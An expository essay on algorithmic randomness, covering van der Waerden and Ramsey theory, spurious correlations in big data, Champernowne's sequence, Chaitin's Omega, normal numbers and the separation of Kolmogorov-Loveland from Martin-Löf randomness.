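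A similar argument shows that every nine-bit string contains three equal bits at equally spaced positions. In a string without this pattern, if bits 4 and 6 were equal, say both 0, then bits 2, 5 and 8 would all have to be 1, since a 0 in any of those places would complete three equally spaced zeros. But positions 2, 5 and 8 are equally spaced, so bits 4 and 6 must differ. Swapping the symbols or reversing the string neither creates nor removes the pattern, so we can assume that bits 4, 5 and 6 are 0, 0 and 1. Then bit 3 must be 1, which makes bit 9 a 0 (because of positions 3, 6 and 9), bit 7 a 1 (5, 7, 9) and bit 1 a 1 (1, 5, 9). Bit 8 must then be 0 (6, 7, 8) and bit 2 must be 1 (2, 5, 8), so bits 1, 2 and 3 are all 1, which is a contradiction.

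Counting the strings that lack the pattern shows how quickly they run out.

| Length | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings without the pattern | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 20 | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| All strings | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |

### What a certain pattern is worth

A property that only one string in 2^s has can shorten a program for that string by up to s bits. Only 6 of the 256 eight-bit strings lack three equal bits at equal spacing, so knowing that a string is one of them saves about 5.4 of its eight bits. Every nine-bit string contains this pattern, so knowing that it is there saves log2(512/512) = 0 bits. Wolfram argues in *Inevitable regularities and Ramsey theory* that knowing such a run exists does not narrow down what the sequence is, so it cannot count as a useful regularity.

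The theorem is equally useless to a gambler. A ticket that pays one dollar if three equally spaced equal bits appear by the ninth toss has a fair price of one dollar, because the pattern is certain to appear. The theorem does not help her bet on the ninth bit either. After 00110011, the next toss is certain to complete the pattern, but it can do so with a 0 or a 1, and a fair coin gives each a probability of one half. If it lands 0, positions 1, 5 and 9 all contain zeros, but the chance of another zero in position 13 is still one half.

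The theorem also doesn't guarantee an infinite progression. Every infinite sequence contains a million equally spaced equal bits somewhere, but a Martin-Löf random sequence cannot have a 0 in every fourth position forever, or a 1 in every odd position. Each progression of equal bits in a random sequence eventually breaks off, and the earlier bits don't help predict where.

### Longer progressions

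Mathematicians know very few of the thresholds. A sequence must contain four equally spaced equal bits once it has 35 bits, five once it has 178 and six once it has 1,132. Kouril and Paul established the 1,132 threshold in 2008, according to MathWorld's *van der Waerden Number*. With three symbols, the threshold is 27 for three equal symbols and 293 for four. With four symbols, it is 76 for three. *Exact Values and Bounds for Four Color Quadratic Polynomial van der Waerden*, a paper from November 2026, still lists only these six values and the nine-bit threshold.

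Van der Waerden's proof gave a general upper bound that grows too fast to write with any fixed number of exponentials. In 2001 Timothy Gowers proved that 2^(2^(2^(2^(2^(k+9))))) bits always contain k equally spaced equal bits. For k = 3 this bound is 2^(2^(2^(2^4096))), although 9 bits are enough. Leng, Sah and Sawhney have since improved the bound for fixed k and a growing number of symbols.

Mathematicians made more progress in 2026 on lower bounds, which they prove by showing that long strings can avoid the pattern. Fox and Hunter (2026), in *Three-color van der Waerden numbers grow super-exponentially*, proved that with three symbols the threshold eventually outgrows every exponential function of k. For bits, Campos, Fox and Schildkraut (2026), in *A new lower bound for two-color van der Waerden numbers*, proved that the threshold is at least about k·2^(k-1) for every large k. Elwyn Berlekamp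 had proved this in 1968 for values of k where k - 1 is prime. The new result confirms Paul Erdős's conjecture that the threshold divided by 2^k grows without limit, and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro found the construction behind it. Erdős also offered $500 for deciding whether the threshold for bits outgrows every exponential. MathWorld still listed that question as open in October 2026.

The strings in these two-symbol proofs are very orderly. Berlekamp used a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements in which one can add, multiply and divide. He took successive powers of one element and wrote 0 for each power in a chosen half of the field and 1 for the rest. Equally spaced positions in the string then correspond to geometric progressions in the field, and a geometric progression of k terms cannot stay within either half. Campos and colleagues combine three or four such fields to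 get a block of about 2^(k-1) bits, repeated k - 1 times. A gambler who has seen the block once can predict every later bit. For k = 3, Berlekamp's method gives 101 written twice with a 0 added at each end. This is 01011010, one of the six eight-bit strings in the table.

Coin tossing produces far longer progressions than the theorem guarantees. Every string of a million bits contains six equally spaced equal bits, since 1,132 bits are enough to guarantee them. A string that long need not contain 18, because Berlekamp's method yields a string of more than two million bits without them. In a million coin tosses, the longest progression usually has about 34 bits. There are about 15 billion ways to choose 34 equally spaced positions among a million, and the bits in any one set are all equal with a probability of about one in 8.6 billion. Like a long run of heads, such a progression does not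 help compress the string, because it would save 33 bits but stating its starting point and spacing takes about 34.

### Complete disorder

Van der Waerden's theorem belongs to *Ramsey theory*, named after the British mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, which studies how large a structure must be before a given pattern is certain to appear. The standard example is a party of six people, which always includes three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. Any guest, say Anna, either knows at least three of the other five or is a stranger to at least three. If she knows three, then either two of them know each other and form a trio of acquaintances with Anna, or all three are strangers to one another. If she is a stranger to three, the same argument works with acquaintances and strangers swapped.

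The mathematician Theodore Motzkin summed up such results by remarking that complete disorder is impossible, which Prömel (2005), in *Complete Disorder is Impossible*, describes as the theme of Ramsey theory. Calude, in *Incompleteness, Complexity, Randomness and Beyond*, concludes from this that if randomness means the absence of all order or pattern, then "in an extreme sense" there is no true randomness, since van der Waerden's theorem shows that every sequence has some order.

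No sequence can avoid every pattern, but this is mainly a reason not to define randomness as the absence of all patterns. No sequence would meet that definition, so it could not distinguish coin tosses from the digits of π. Martin-Löf's tests avoid the problem because they reject only what coin tossing would almost never produce, and coin tossing produces equally spaced equal bits every time.

### Spurious correlations

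In *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (2016), the computer scientist Cristian Calude and the mathematician Giuseppe Longo applied Ramsey theory to large databases. They were responding to a 2008 essay in which Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, argued that with enough data, correlations can replace scientific theories. In their example, an analyst assigns one of a few symbols to each record in a database, by any rule. If the database is large enough, the same symbol must occur at k equally spaced places, and the analyst may take this pattern for a law. Ramsey's own theorem extends the argument to relations between pairs, trios or larger groups of records.

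These patterns occur in every large enough database, including one filled by tossing coins. Calude and Longo therefore call a correlation *spurious* if it appears in a randomly generated database. They conclude that the overwhelming majority of correlations in very large databases are spurious.

Calude and Longo are right that size alone can produce a regularity, so finding one is not in itself evidence of a cause. But the patterns that size guarantees are short. By Berlekamp's bound, a database must have more than 2.5 × 10^32 bits to guarantee 102 equally spaced equal bits. They quote a 2011 IBM estimate that people were creating 2.5 quintillion bytes of data a day. At that rate, filling such a database would take about 35 billion years.

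Chance correlations turned up by searching are a much bigger source of false leads. A table with 1,000 columns of coin tosses has 499,500 pairs of columns. If an analyst looks for a correlation that chance produces in one pair in a thousand, she will find about 500. This supports Calude and Longo's warning, but the number of false leads depends on how many places the analyst looks and has little to do with Ramsey theory.

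The step from "many" to "the overwhelming majority" is weaker. It relies on the fact that almost all long strings are incompressible, and so treats a database as if someone had picked it at random from all possible strings. Real databases do not arise that way. Calude and Longo calculate that a random string of 2,048 bits has a probability below 10^-82 of being compressible by 13.6 percent. They take the 13.6 percent from the average performance of the best ordinary compression software on real files. Files that shrink by that much are not typical strings, so counting typical strings reveals little about the correlations in such files.

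Read literally, the definition also makes every correlation spurious, because every finite pattern appears somewhere in a random sequence. That includes the correlation between smallpox inoculation and protection from severe smallpox, which Calude and Longo cite as a real discovery. A large enough table of coin tosses would include a stretch that seemed to show the same correlation, but that coincidence would not be evidence against inoculation.

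Calude and Svozil (2019) partly accept this in *Spurious, Emergent Laws in Number Worlds*, which extends the argument to the laws of nature. They hold that the same pattern can be spurious in a random sequence and not spurious in one that a program computes, and they stress that "spurious does not mean wrong". Whether a pattern is spurious then depends on the data in which it occurs, so an analyst who wants to use the word has to know something about where the data came from.

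How often a pattern occurs can be evidence of structure. A. W. Goodman showed that at a large party, at least about a quarter of all trios are mutual acquaintances or mutual strangers, no matter who knows whom. If coin tosses decided who knows whom, the share would also be about a quarter, so a share of one half would be evidence of structure, such as groups of friends. Calude and Svozil report Pawliuk's suggestion to use Goodman's inequality in this way to test whether a data set is random.

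Calude and Longo add that no algorithm can separate the correlations due to size from the others. Whole databases present a similar obstacle, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. A single correlation is easier to check, because the analyst can write it down and then collect new data. If the data are coin tosses and the pattern is a 0 in every fourth position, the pattern has an even chance of failing at the next such position and less than one chance in a thousand of holding for the next ten.

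## Champernowne's sequence and Chaitin's Omega

A sequence can contain every finite pattern exactly as often as coin tossing would produce it and still be completely predictable. D. G. Champernowne gave the standard example in 1933, a decimal number whose digits are the whole numbers in order, 0.123456789101112... The binary version joins all binary strings in order of length: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. It begins with the 26-bit string that Vitányi used to show that an orderly string can look random. Omega, which Gregory Chaitin defined in 1975, contains every pattern at the same frequencies, but no program can write out its bits and no computable betting strategy succeeds on them.

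### Why Champernowne's sequence is normal

Émile Borel introduced normal numbers in 1909. A number is normal in base 2 if its binary digits form a normal sequence, and normal in base 10 if every block of k decimal digits has limiting frequency 10^-k. Borel proved that a number picked at random between 0 and 1 is normal in every base with probability 1. In any base, the digits of a number picked this way are independent and equally likely to take each value, so by the law of large numbers each block has its expected limiting frequency with probability 1. The exceptions for each base and block therefore have probability zero, and because there are only countably many bases and blocks, all the exceptions together also have probability zero.

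Borel's proof doesn't give an example of a normal number, but Champernowne's construction does, and the proof that his number is normal is short enough to be an exercise in *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026). For the binary version, the proof counts how often a given block of k bits appears in the part of the sequence that lists all 2^m strings of m bits. The block can start at any of m - k + 1 positions within a string, and at each position exactly one in every 2^k strings contains it. The remaining starting positions, where the block would run into the next string, make up a share of (k - 1)/m, which goes to zero as the strings get longer.

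Stopping partway through the strings of m bits upsets the balance only slightly. Halfway through, every m-bit string listed so far begins with 0, but the other m − 1 bits are balanced overall.

This imbalance shrinks very slowly. The first million bits contain 489,631 ones, about 10,400 short of half. In a million coin tosses, the number of heads is usually within a few hundred of half and almost never off by more than 2,500. Halfway through the strings of each length, the shortfall in the first n bits is more than n/(6 log2(n)) ones. The law of the iterated logarithm limits a random sequence to deviations not much larger than √n, so Champernowne's sequence violates that law and fails a Martin-Löf test. Normality allows this because it determines only the limit of each frequency, not how quickly the frequency converges.

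A gambler can ignore these statistics and double her money on every bit of Champernowne's sequence, because a few lines of code generate it. A program for the first n bits needs only those lines and the number n, which takes about log2(n) bits to write. For the first million bits, that is 20 bits plus the fixed instructions. For most n, no program can be much shorter, because counting the output bits gives n, and most numbers have no description much shorter than log2(n) bits. The same holds for an endless row of zeros, so the first n bits of the two sequences have the same complexity up to a constant. Requiring normality in every base would not rule out computable sequences either, since in 2002 Verónica Becher and Santiago Figueira described a computable number with that property.

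### The digits of π and the square root of 2

A program can also compute the digits of π, so a gambler can predict them. According to *Abelian-normal decimal expansions* (2026), the normality of naturally occurring constants such as π and e is a major open problem, unlike the normality of constants that mathematicians build by stringing digits together.

The statistical evidence that π's digits are evenly distributed is strong. Razeto and Rossi (2026), in *Can π generate itself?*, used the 314 trillion decimal digits from a record computation at the end of 2025. They cut the digits into groups of fourteen, read each group as the two coordinates of a point in a square, and counted how many of the 22.4 trillion points fell inside a quarter circle. The expected share is π/4, and the digits gave an estimate for π of 3.14159313, 1.4 standard errors from the true value. They also checked how often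 each of the ten million seven-digit strings appeared in each of the 628 files of digits, and found no bias.

No finite number of digits can prove that a sequence is normal, because normality is a property of the limit. Failing a statistical test on finitely many digits does not disprove normality either. Champernowne's sequence is provably normal, yet a simple count of ones in its first million bits shows that it was not produced by coin flips. The digits of π pass such tests, but there is no proof that they are normal.

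In 1950, Borel called it one of the most important problems in mathematics to decide whether digits like those of the square root of 2 obey all the laws of chance. Known results are still far from an answer. In a normal sequence of bits, all 2^n blocks of n bits occur, which gives 1,048,576 blocks of 20 bits, while the general theorem for irrational numbers guarantees only 21. For the square root of 2, Stephan (2026) proved in *The exponent 1/4 in three complexity bounds* that, for any η below 1/4, the number of different blocks of n bits exceeds n·(log n)^η for infinitely many n. The previous record for the exponent was 1/11.

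Even the share of ones among the binary digits of √2 is unknown. Richard Isaac claimed in 2006 that it is one half. His method compares two numbers, 1 - √2/4 ≈ 0.646 and (√2 - 1)/2 ≈ 0.207. The first has the bits of √2 shifted by two places, with zeros and ones swapped, and the second has the bits of √2 shifted by one place. The squares of the two numbers differ by exactly 3/8, so the bits of the squares agree from the fourth place on. Isaac argued that changing finitely many bits of a number never alters the long-run share of ones in its square root. If that were true, √2 would have equal shares of ones and zeros.

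In October 2026, Stephan showed in *Isaac's Condition (TU) is false* that the condition fails. One of his proofs starts with a number whose bits are all zero except every third one, which is set by a coin flip. Half of this number has ones in at most a third of its places. Stephan squares the halved number, adds 1/4, which changes only the second bit, and takes the square root. For almost every starting number, ones make up half the bits of the result, so changing one bit of the square raised the share of ones in its square root from at most a third to half. Stephan verified his proofs with the proof checker Lean. Isaac's reduction is valid but depends on the false condition, so the question about √2 was still open.

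Much weaker statements about the digits of natural constants can also take years to prove. The Erdős-Borwein constant is the sum 1 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/15 + ..., where each denominator is one less than a power of 2. Richard Crandall asked in 2012 whether the block 11 occurs infinitely often in its binary digits. Campbell (2026) proved that it does in *On the binary digits of the Erdős–Borwein constant*, with extensive help from GPT-5.5 Pro. If the constant were normal, 11 would have to make up a quarter of all two-bit blocks.

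A proof that π or √2 is normal would put them in the same class as Champernowne's sequence, since short programs compute both.

### The probability that a program halts

Omega is the probability that a universal computer halts when a coin supplies its program. The computer accepts only programs that mark their own end. Whenever it needs another bit of its program, someone tosses a coin and feeds in the result. A given program of k bits comes up with probability 2^-k, so

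Omega = the sum of 2^-(length of p) over all programs p that halt.

No valid program is the beginning of another, so a series of coin tosses can produce at most one of them, and the sum of their probabilities cannot exceed 1. Each universal computer has its own Omega.

A program can approximate Omega from below. It runs all programs in parallel, giving each a little more time in turn, and adds 2^-k to a running total whenever a program of k bits halts. The total rises towards Omega but cannot be used to work out how much is still missing, since a very short program might halt only after trillions of years.

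Anyone who knew the first n bits of Omega could tell which programs of up to n bits ever halt. For example, if the first three bits are 010, Omega is between 0.25 and 0.375. Suppose the approximation is run until the total passes 0.25 and stands at 0.27. If another program of up to three bits halted later, it would add at least 0.125 and bring the total to at least 0.395, which is more than Omega. So any program of up to three bits that has not halted by this point never will. The same reasoning works for every n, because a program of up to n bits adds at least 2^-n to the total.

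The first 20 bits of Omega therefore determine which of the 2,097,150 strings of up to 20 bits are programs that halt. The answers can be compressed this much because they are far from independent. Someone who knew only how many of the strings are programs that halt could run them all in parallel until that many had halted, then conclude that the others never would.

Many mathematical questions amount to asking whether some program halts. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can check the even numbers one by one and halt at the first exception, so the conjecture is true exactly when this program runs forever. *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (Barmpalias, 2017) reports a calculation that the first 7,780 bits of one Omega contain the answer to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According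 to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis on 20 November 2026 while working with Anthropic's internal Claude models, so mathematicians no longer need those bits to know that a program searching for a counterexample never halts.

The physicist Charles Bennett wrote that Omega "embodies an enormous amount of wisdom in a very small space". Nobody could use it in practice, because the procedure for extracting its information has to run until the slowest halting program of up to n bits has finished. That time grows faster than any computable function of n, since otherwise a program could decide whether another program halts by waiting long enough.

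### Why Omega is random

In *Chaitin Ω numbers and halting problems* (2009), Tadaki credits Chaitin with using this connection to halting to prove that Omega is random. Chaitin's *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega* (2005) gives a short version of the argument. Given the first n bits of Omega, we can run the procedure until every program of up to n bits that will ever halt has halted, then collect their outputs and print the first string not among them. No program of up to n bits outputs this string, so its complexity is greater than n.

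But the procedure produced the string from the first n bits of Omega and c bits of fixed instructions. A program for those first n bits that was more than c bits shorter than n would therefore give a program of fewer than n bits for the string, which is impossible. So for every n,

K(first n bits of Omega) ≥ n - c.

By the Levin-Schnorr theorem, Omega is Martin-Löf random. It is also normal in every base.

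Omega has a short, exact definition, which most random sequences lack. It is still random, because Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of programs, and Omega's definition is not a program that outputs it. Omega also contains a wealth of information, but its bits have no redundancy, so a program given some of them cannot use them to shorten the description of the rest.

An uncomputable sequence need not be random. The infinite *halting sequence* has a 1 for every string that is a halting program and a 0 for every other string. No program can compute it, but a gambler can still make money betting on its bits. She can recognise infinitely many programs that plainly halt, such as those that print a stored string and stop. If she bets on a 1 only when one of these comes up, she never loses.

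Before Chaitin, mathematicians knew that almost all sequences are Martin-Löf random, but their examples were much less concrete than Omega. Later work showed that a number between 0 and 1 is the Omega of some universal computer exactly when it is Martin-Löf random and a program can approximate it from below.

In *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, Calude, Dinneen and Shu computed the first 64 bits of one Omega. They found all the halting programs of up to 84 bits for a particular computer and proved that longer programs could not change those 64 bits. The proof was necessary because, as Calude points out, the contributions of longer programs can carry over into early positions, so knowing every halting program of up to n bits may not settle even one bit of Omega. Computing these bits is compatible with Omega's randomness, since a program can always contain a finite number of bits and print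 them.

### Messages inside random sequences

Other random sequences besides Omega also contain useful information. The *Kučera-Gács theorem*, which Antonín Kučera and Péter Gács proved independently in the mid-1980s, states that for every infinite sequence X there is a Martin-Löf random sequence R from which a program can compute X. X can be completely orderly, or it can record whether each statement of arithmetic is true.

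Nandakumar, S and Tiwari (2026), in *Resource bounded Kučera–Gács Theorems*, prove a version for gamblers with limited computing time, and their proof shows how the message is encoded. The gamblers' strategies run in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of bits seen. A single, slightly slower strategy succeeds on every sequence where any of them does, so the proof only has to prevent that one from succeeding.

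They build R in stages. At stage i, they list all the ways to extend R by i + log2(1 + i²) bits, rounded up. The odds are fair, so the gambler's average capital over all these extensions equals her current capital. Therefore at least a fraction 1/(1 + i²) of the extensions are safe, meaning that she multiplies her capital by less than 1 + 1/i². There are at least 2^i safe extensions, enough to assign a different one to each string of i bits. They then read the next i bits of X and extend R with the extension assigned to that string.

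Over all the stages, the gambler's capital grows by a factor of at most (1 + 1)(1 + 1/4)(1 + 1/9)..., which is about 3.7. A program that knows her strategy can make the same lists and read off X. By this method, the first million bits of X take up only about 1,026,000 bits of R.

The proof is harder for Martin-Löf random sequences because the gambler's best strategy is only computably enumerable, so a program that decodes R cannot simply calculate which extensions are safe. Gács still needed only slightly more than n bits of R to encode the first n bits of X.

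Nandakumar and colleagues prove that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can't decode every sequence X from R, even if R only has to be normal. Whatever such a machine produces from a normal sequence has a limiting frequency for each symbol. Some sequences have no such frequencies, such as one made of alternating runs of zeros and ones in which each run is as long as everything before it.

The theorem chooses R after X, to fit it, so it does not imply that coin tosses are full of hidden messages. Gerald Sacks proved that if X is uncomputable, the probability that a program can compute it from a sequence of fair coin tosses is zero. Levin, in *Assumptions of Randomness in Cosmology Models*, notes that a random sequence of digits either obeys all the probability-one laws of mathematics or has infinite information about some uncomputable but definable object. Omega has such information about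 the halting sequence. Levin calls the second possibility "really weird" and holds that such a sequence cannot be generated.

### Tests that every sequence fails

No sequence passes every possible test, because for any sequence there is a test that rejects exactly that sequence. A sequence can therefore be random only relative to a class of tests that excludes that one.

A program can generate this test for Champernowne's sequence, so the sequence is not Martin-Löf random. No ordinary program can generate it for Omega, because the program would have to compute Omega. A program that can look up entries in the halting sequence can do so. Omega is greater than a given fraction if the approximation from below ever passes that fraction, which is a question about whether a program halts. By looking up the answers to a series of such questions, the program can find any number of bits of Omega. So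 Omega is random relative to tests that ordinary programs generate, but not relative to tests that programs with access to the halting sequence generate. Coin tosses pass these stronger tests too, with probability 1, but every sequence they could produce fails some still stronger test.

Weaker classes of tests let more sequences count as random. Schnorr and H. Stimm proved in 1972 that a sequence is normal exactly when no gambler with a fixed, finite memory succeeds on it. Champernowne's sequence is therefore random for such gamblers, who cannot keep track of ever longer strings. Some computable sequences are random for every polynomial-time gambler. A program can produce one by simulating the slightly slower strategy that Nandakumar and colleagues use and always writing the bit on which that strategy does not gain.

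Once the class of tests is fixed, whether a sequence passes them does not depend on anyone's opinion or knowledge. Every sequence has some structure, but Champernowne's sequence and Omega differ in whether a program can detect it. The distinction between having structure and having detectable structure also matters for anyone who, like Calude and Svozil, imagines a universe as one long sequence of bits.

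### What a formal system can prove about complexity

Almost all strings are incompressible, but mathematicians can prove that a particular string is incompressible in only finitely many cases. This follows from *Chaitin's incompleteness theorem*, which applies to any *formal system*, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof precise enough for a program to list all the theorems. The standard example is ZFC, the system of set theory that underlies most of modern mathematics. If a formal system proves only true statements, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove of any particular string that its complexity is greater than L.

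The proof adapts an old paradox, which Bédard (2025) presents in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* using the phrase "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less". That phrase has nineteen syllables, so it describes a number that supposedly has no such short description. In Chaitin's version, a program searches the system's proofs for the first one showing that some string has complexity greater than L, and outputs that string.

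Suppose the system and the search instructions take up 10,000 bits, and let L be 10,100. Including L adds 14 bits, or 29 if the program uses the crude method of marking where the number ends, so the program has fewer than 10,100 bits. If it found a proof, it would output a string that no program of up to 10,100 bits can output. This is impossible, so the search never ends, and the system contains no such proof.

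If a coin is tossed 10,200 times, the complexity of the resulting string is almost certainly greater than 10,100, because fewer than one in 2^99 strings of that length can be produced by a program of 10,100 bits or fewer. The statement that the string's complexity is greater than 10,100 is therefore almost certainly true, but the system cannot prove it.

Proving that a string is compressible is much easier, because it only takes running a short program that outputs it. But a mathematician who finds no pattern in a long string, or in a long record of measurements, cannot prove that none exists. Bédard notes that, by a similar argument, a formal system can prove only finitely many programs to be the shortest for their output.

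A system that proves only true statements can also determine only finitely many bits of Omega. If it could determine infinitely many, a gambler could search its theorems for ever later positions whose bits it determines, bet everything on each one, and never lose, which is impossible because Omega is random. Chaitin showed, for one system and a universal computer he programmed himself, that the number of bits is at most the system's complexity plus 15,328.

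How many bits of Omega a formal system can determine depends on how the computer is described. Robert Solovay constructed a universal computer for which ZFC cannot determine a single bit of Omega. Calude later proved that every Omega below one half is the halting probability of a computer of this kind. Each of these numbers is also the Omega of other computers for which ZFC can determine as many bits as one likes, though always finitely many. The difficulty therefore comes from proving that a particular program is linked to a number, not from the number alone.

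This weakens one of Chaitin's philosophical conclusions. In *An Algorithmic God* (Chaitin, 2015), he argues that the bits of Omega "are mathematical truths that are true for no reason". He has a good case for the sequence as a whole, because no finite theory accounts for more than finitely many of the bits, but a single bit can have an ordinary explanation. Calude and colleagues established the first 64 bits of one Omega by listing programs that halt and proving that the others could not change those bits.

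## A sequence that no computable gambler can beat but that fails a test for randomness

Champernowne's sequence contains every pattern at the right frequency, yet a gambler who can compute it wins every bet. Von Mises's 1919 definition excludes such sequences because it requires the proportion of ones to stay the same in every subsequence that a gambler could choose to bet on. A program can compute Champernowne's sequence and select only the positions that hold a 1, so the proportion of ones among the selected bits is 1 instead of one half.

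Von Mises called a sequence that meets his requirement a *collective*. As Vitányi recounts, von Mises treated the failure of every gambling system as a fact of experience, confirmed by casinos and insurance companies, and put it at the foundation of probability, just as physicists had put the energy principle at the foundation of physics. Turning this idea into a satisfactory definition took decades, and one of the main questions it raised stayed open until November 2026.

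### Selection rules and Ville's sequence

A *selection rule* goes through a sequence and must decide, before each bit appears, whether to select it. Muchnik, Semenov and Uspensky (1998), in *Mathematical metaphysics of randomness*, give an example of a rule that breaks this condition by selecting each bit that has a 0 on both sides. Applied to 010101..., it selects only ones, but no gambler could use it because she would need to know the bit after the one she was betting on.

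In the 1930s Abraham Wald proved that collectives exist for any countable list of rules, such as Church's list of all the rules that a program can carry out. *An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness II* (2019) notes that Ville's objection, that some collectives are clearly not random, applies to every such list. The method in *Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville* is easiest to follow with two rules. Rule A selects every bit that comes after a 1, and rule B selects every bit in an even position. Before writing each bit, we check which of the rules would select it. For each combination of rules, the bits we write alternate between 1 and 0, starting with 1.

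| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that select the bit | none | A and B | A | A and B | none | B | A | B |
| Bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After eight bits every combination has come up twice and the pattern starts again, so the sequence is 11100100 repeated forever. Rule A selects 1100 from each block of eight and rule B selects 1010, so half of the bits each rule selects are ones. But ones and zeros alternate within each combination, and the ones always come first, so the number of zeros can equal the number of ones but never exceed it.

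With k rules there are 2^k combinations, so the ones never outnumber the zeros by more than 2^k. For an infinite list of rules, the proof adds them slowly enough that the extra combinations don't affect the limiting proportions.

A gambler who knows that the zeros never overtake the ones can win unlimited money. Suppose she starts with one dollar and bets one dollar on 1 every time. Her capital is always one dollar plus the lead of the ones, so she never goes broke, and if the lead grows without bound, so does her capital. Otherwise, there is some number m such that the lead returns to m infinitely often but eventually stops falling below it. From then on, whenever the lead is m, the next bit must be a 1, and she can bet everything on it. She does not know m or when the lead stops falling below it, but she can open a separate account for each possibility.

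Selection rules don't detect this one-sided behaviour because they only reveal proportions. According to *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009), Wald could have noticed the problem, since his construction of collectives produces such behaviour as a byproduct.

### Selecting bits from a random sequence

Martin-Löf random sequences satisfy a stronger version of von Mises's requirement. If a computable selection rule picks infinitely many bits from such a sequence, the selected bits are also Martin-Löf random. Otherwise, some computably enumerable betting strategy would succeed on the selected bits, and a gambler could beat the original sequence by following that strategy on those bits and betting nothing on the rest. Her capital would also be computably enumerable, which is a contradiction because no computably enumerable strategy succeeds on a Martin-Löf random sequence.

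For example, suppose a rule reads a random sequence, waits for nineteen zeros in a row, selects the next bit, and repeats. The selected bits also form a random sequence, in which ones and zeros are equally frequent in the limit. If the rule selects the next ten bits each time, 1 in 1,024 of the selected blocks will still be all zeros. A program can find runs of zeros by reading the sequence, but no computable rule can pick out such ordered stretches before reading them.

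The reverse doesn't hold, because a sequence can yield random selections without being random. If someone writes every bit of a random sequence twice, the bits in odd positions form a random sequence and so do the bits in even positions, but a gambler can double her money on every second bit. Merkle, Miller and colleagues (2005), in *Kolmogorov-Loveland Randomness and Stochasticity*, cite van Lambalgen's theorem that a sequence is Martin-Löf random if and only if its even half is random and its odd half is random against tests that can consult the even half.

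### Reading the bits in any order

Kolmogorov and the American mathematician Donald Loveland also studied selection rules that can examine the bits of a sequence out of order. Muchnik and colleagues turned the idea into a betting game. At each step the gambler chooses any unread position, stakes some or none of her capital on its bit, and then sees the bit. A sequence is *Kolmogorov-Loveland random* if no computable strategy in this game lets her capital grow without bound.

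Reading in a different order helps only if the gambler can leave some bits unread. Merkle and colleagues show that for any strategy that eventually reads every position of every sequence, some left-to-right strategy succeeds on every sequence where the first one does.

In the ordinary game, a gambler with two strategies can split her money between them and succeed wherever either one does. This can fail in the any-order game, because one strategy may read a bit that the other must leave unread until later. Merkle and colleagues describe two strategies, at least one of which beats any given sequence whose ones a program can list, such as the halting sequence. One stakes two thirds of its capital on 0 every time, which succeeds if ones are rare enough. The other waits for the program to list the position of a 1 in a region set aside for that program, then goes to that position and bets on a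 1. Merkle and colleagues also prove that no single strategy beats all of these sequences.

Every Martin-Löf random sequence is Kolmogorov-Loveland random. The gambler never reads the same position twice, so if the bits come from fair coin flips, her bets are fair in whatever order she reads them. The probability that a given strategy ever turns one dollar into more than 2^m dollars is therefore at most 2^-m, and a program can list the finite patterns of bits that lead to such a win. The sets of sequences containing these patterns, one set for each m, form a Martin-Löf test, and every sequence that the strategy beats fails it.

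Muchnik and colleagues left open in 1998 whether computable gamblers who choose the order in which they bet on a sequence's bits can beat every sequence that fails a Martin-Löf test. If they could, the standard definition of randomness would have a fully computable form. Schnorr had objected that a gambler cannot calculate the strategies that define Martin-Löf randomness. Merkle and colleagues said that a computable form would be a striking argument against Schnorr, but that most researchers expected the two notions of randomness to differ.

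*Strong Medvedev reducibilities and the KL-randomness problem* (Kjos-Hanssen and Webb, 2022) described the question as still open. *Betting strategies with bounded splits* (2022) proved that, under certain conditions on how many of the opening bits the strategies bet on, no pair of strategies can beat every sequence that fails a Martin-Löf test.

### Three linked bits

In November 2026, Liu and Meng proved in *Separating Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness* that some sequences fail a Martin-Löf test even though no computable gambler can beat them, regardless of the order in which it bets on their bits.

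Three fair bits whose sum must be even illustrate the idea. The possibilities are 000, 011, 101 and 110, each with probability one quarter. Any two of the bits are independent, but together they determine the third. Anyone who has seen all three can check that the sum is even. A gambler who knows which three bits belong together can read two without betting, work out the third and double her money by betting it all on that bit. If she learns which bits belong together only after reading all three, she can't make money from the pattern.

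A single linked trio is too little evidence for a test. A million bits contain about 1.7 × 10^17 trios, and about half have an even sum by chance. Specifying a trio takes about 57 bits, and knowing that its sum is even saves only one. A test needs many equations that a short program can describe together, and a gambler must be unable to find out which bits they link until it is too late to profit from betting on them.

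Merkle and colleagues had earlier built a sequence with linked bits that a gambler can beat. They divide the sequence into intervals, fill all but the last position of each with random bits, and set the last bit so that the interval's sum is even. If a program chooses positions in advance and leaves out infinitely many, it leaves out at least one bit from almost every interval. Without that bit, the even sum gives no information about the others, so every such selection is random.

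The gambler wins by reading from left to right. She cannot compute exactly where an interval ends, but she can narrow the end down to a few candidates. At each candidate she bets that the sum will be even, doubling her stake until she wins. The candidate lists are short enough for this to make a profit in the long run. Liu and Meng had to make their linked bits much harder to locate.

### Blocks of equations with short descriptions

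Liu and Meng choose infinitely many non-overlapping finite blocks of positions. The bits in each block must satisfy r equations, each requiring the sum of certain bits to be even or odd. No equation follows from the others, so coin tosses satisfy all of them with probability 2^-r. They pick a solution for each block at random and fill every other position with fair coin tosses.

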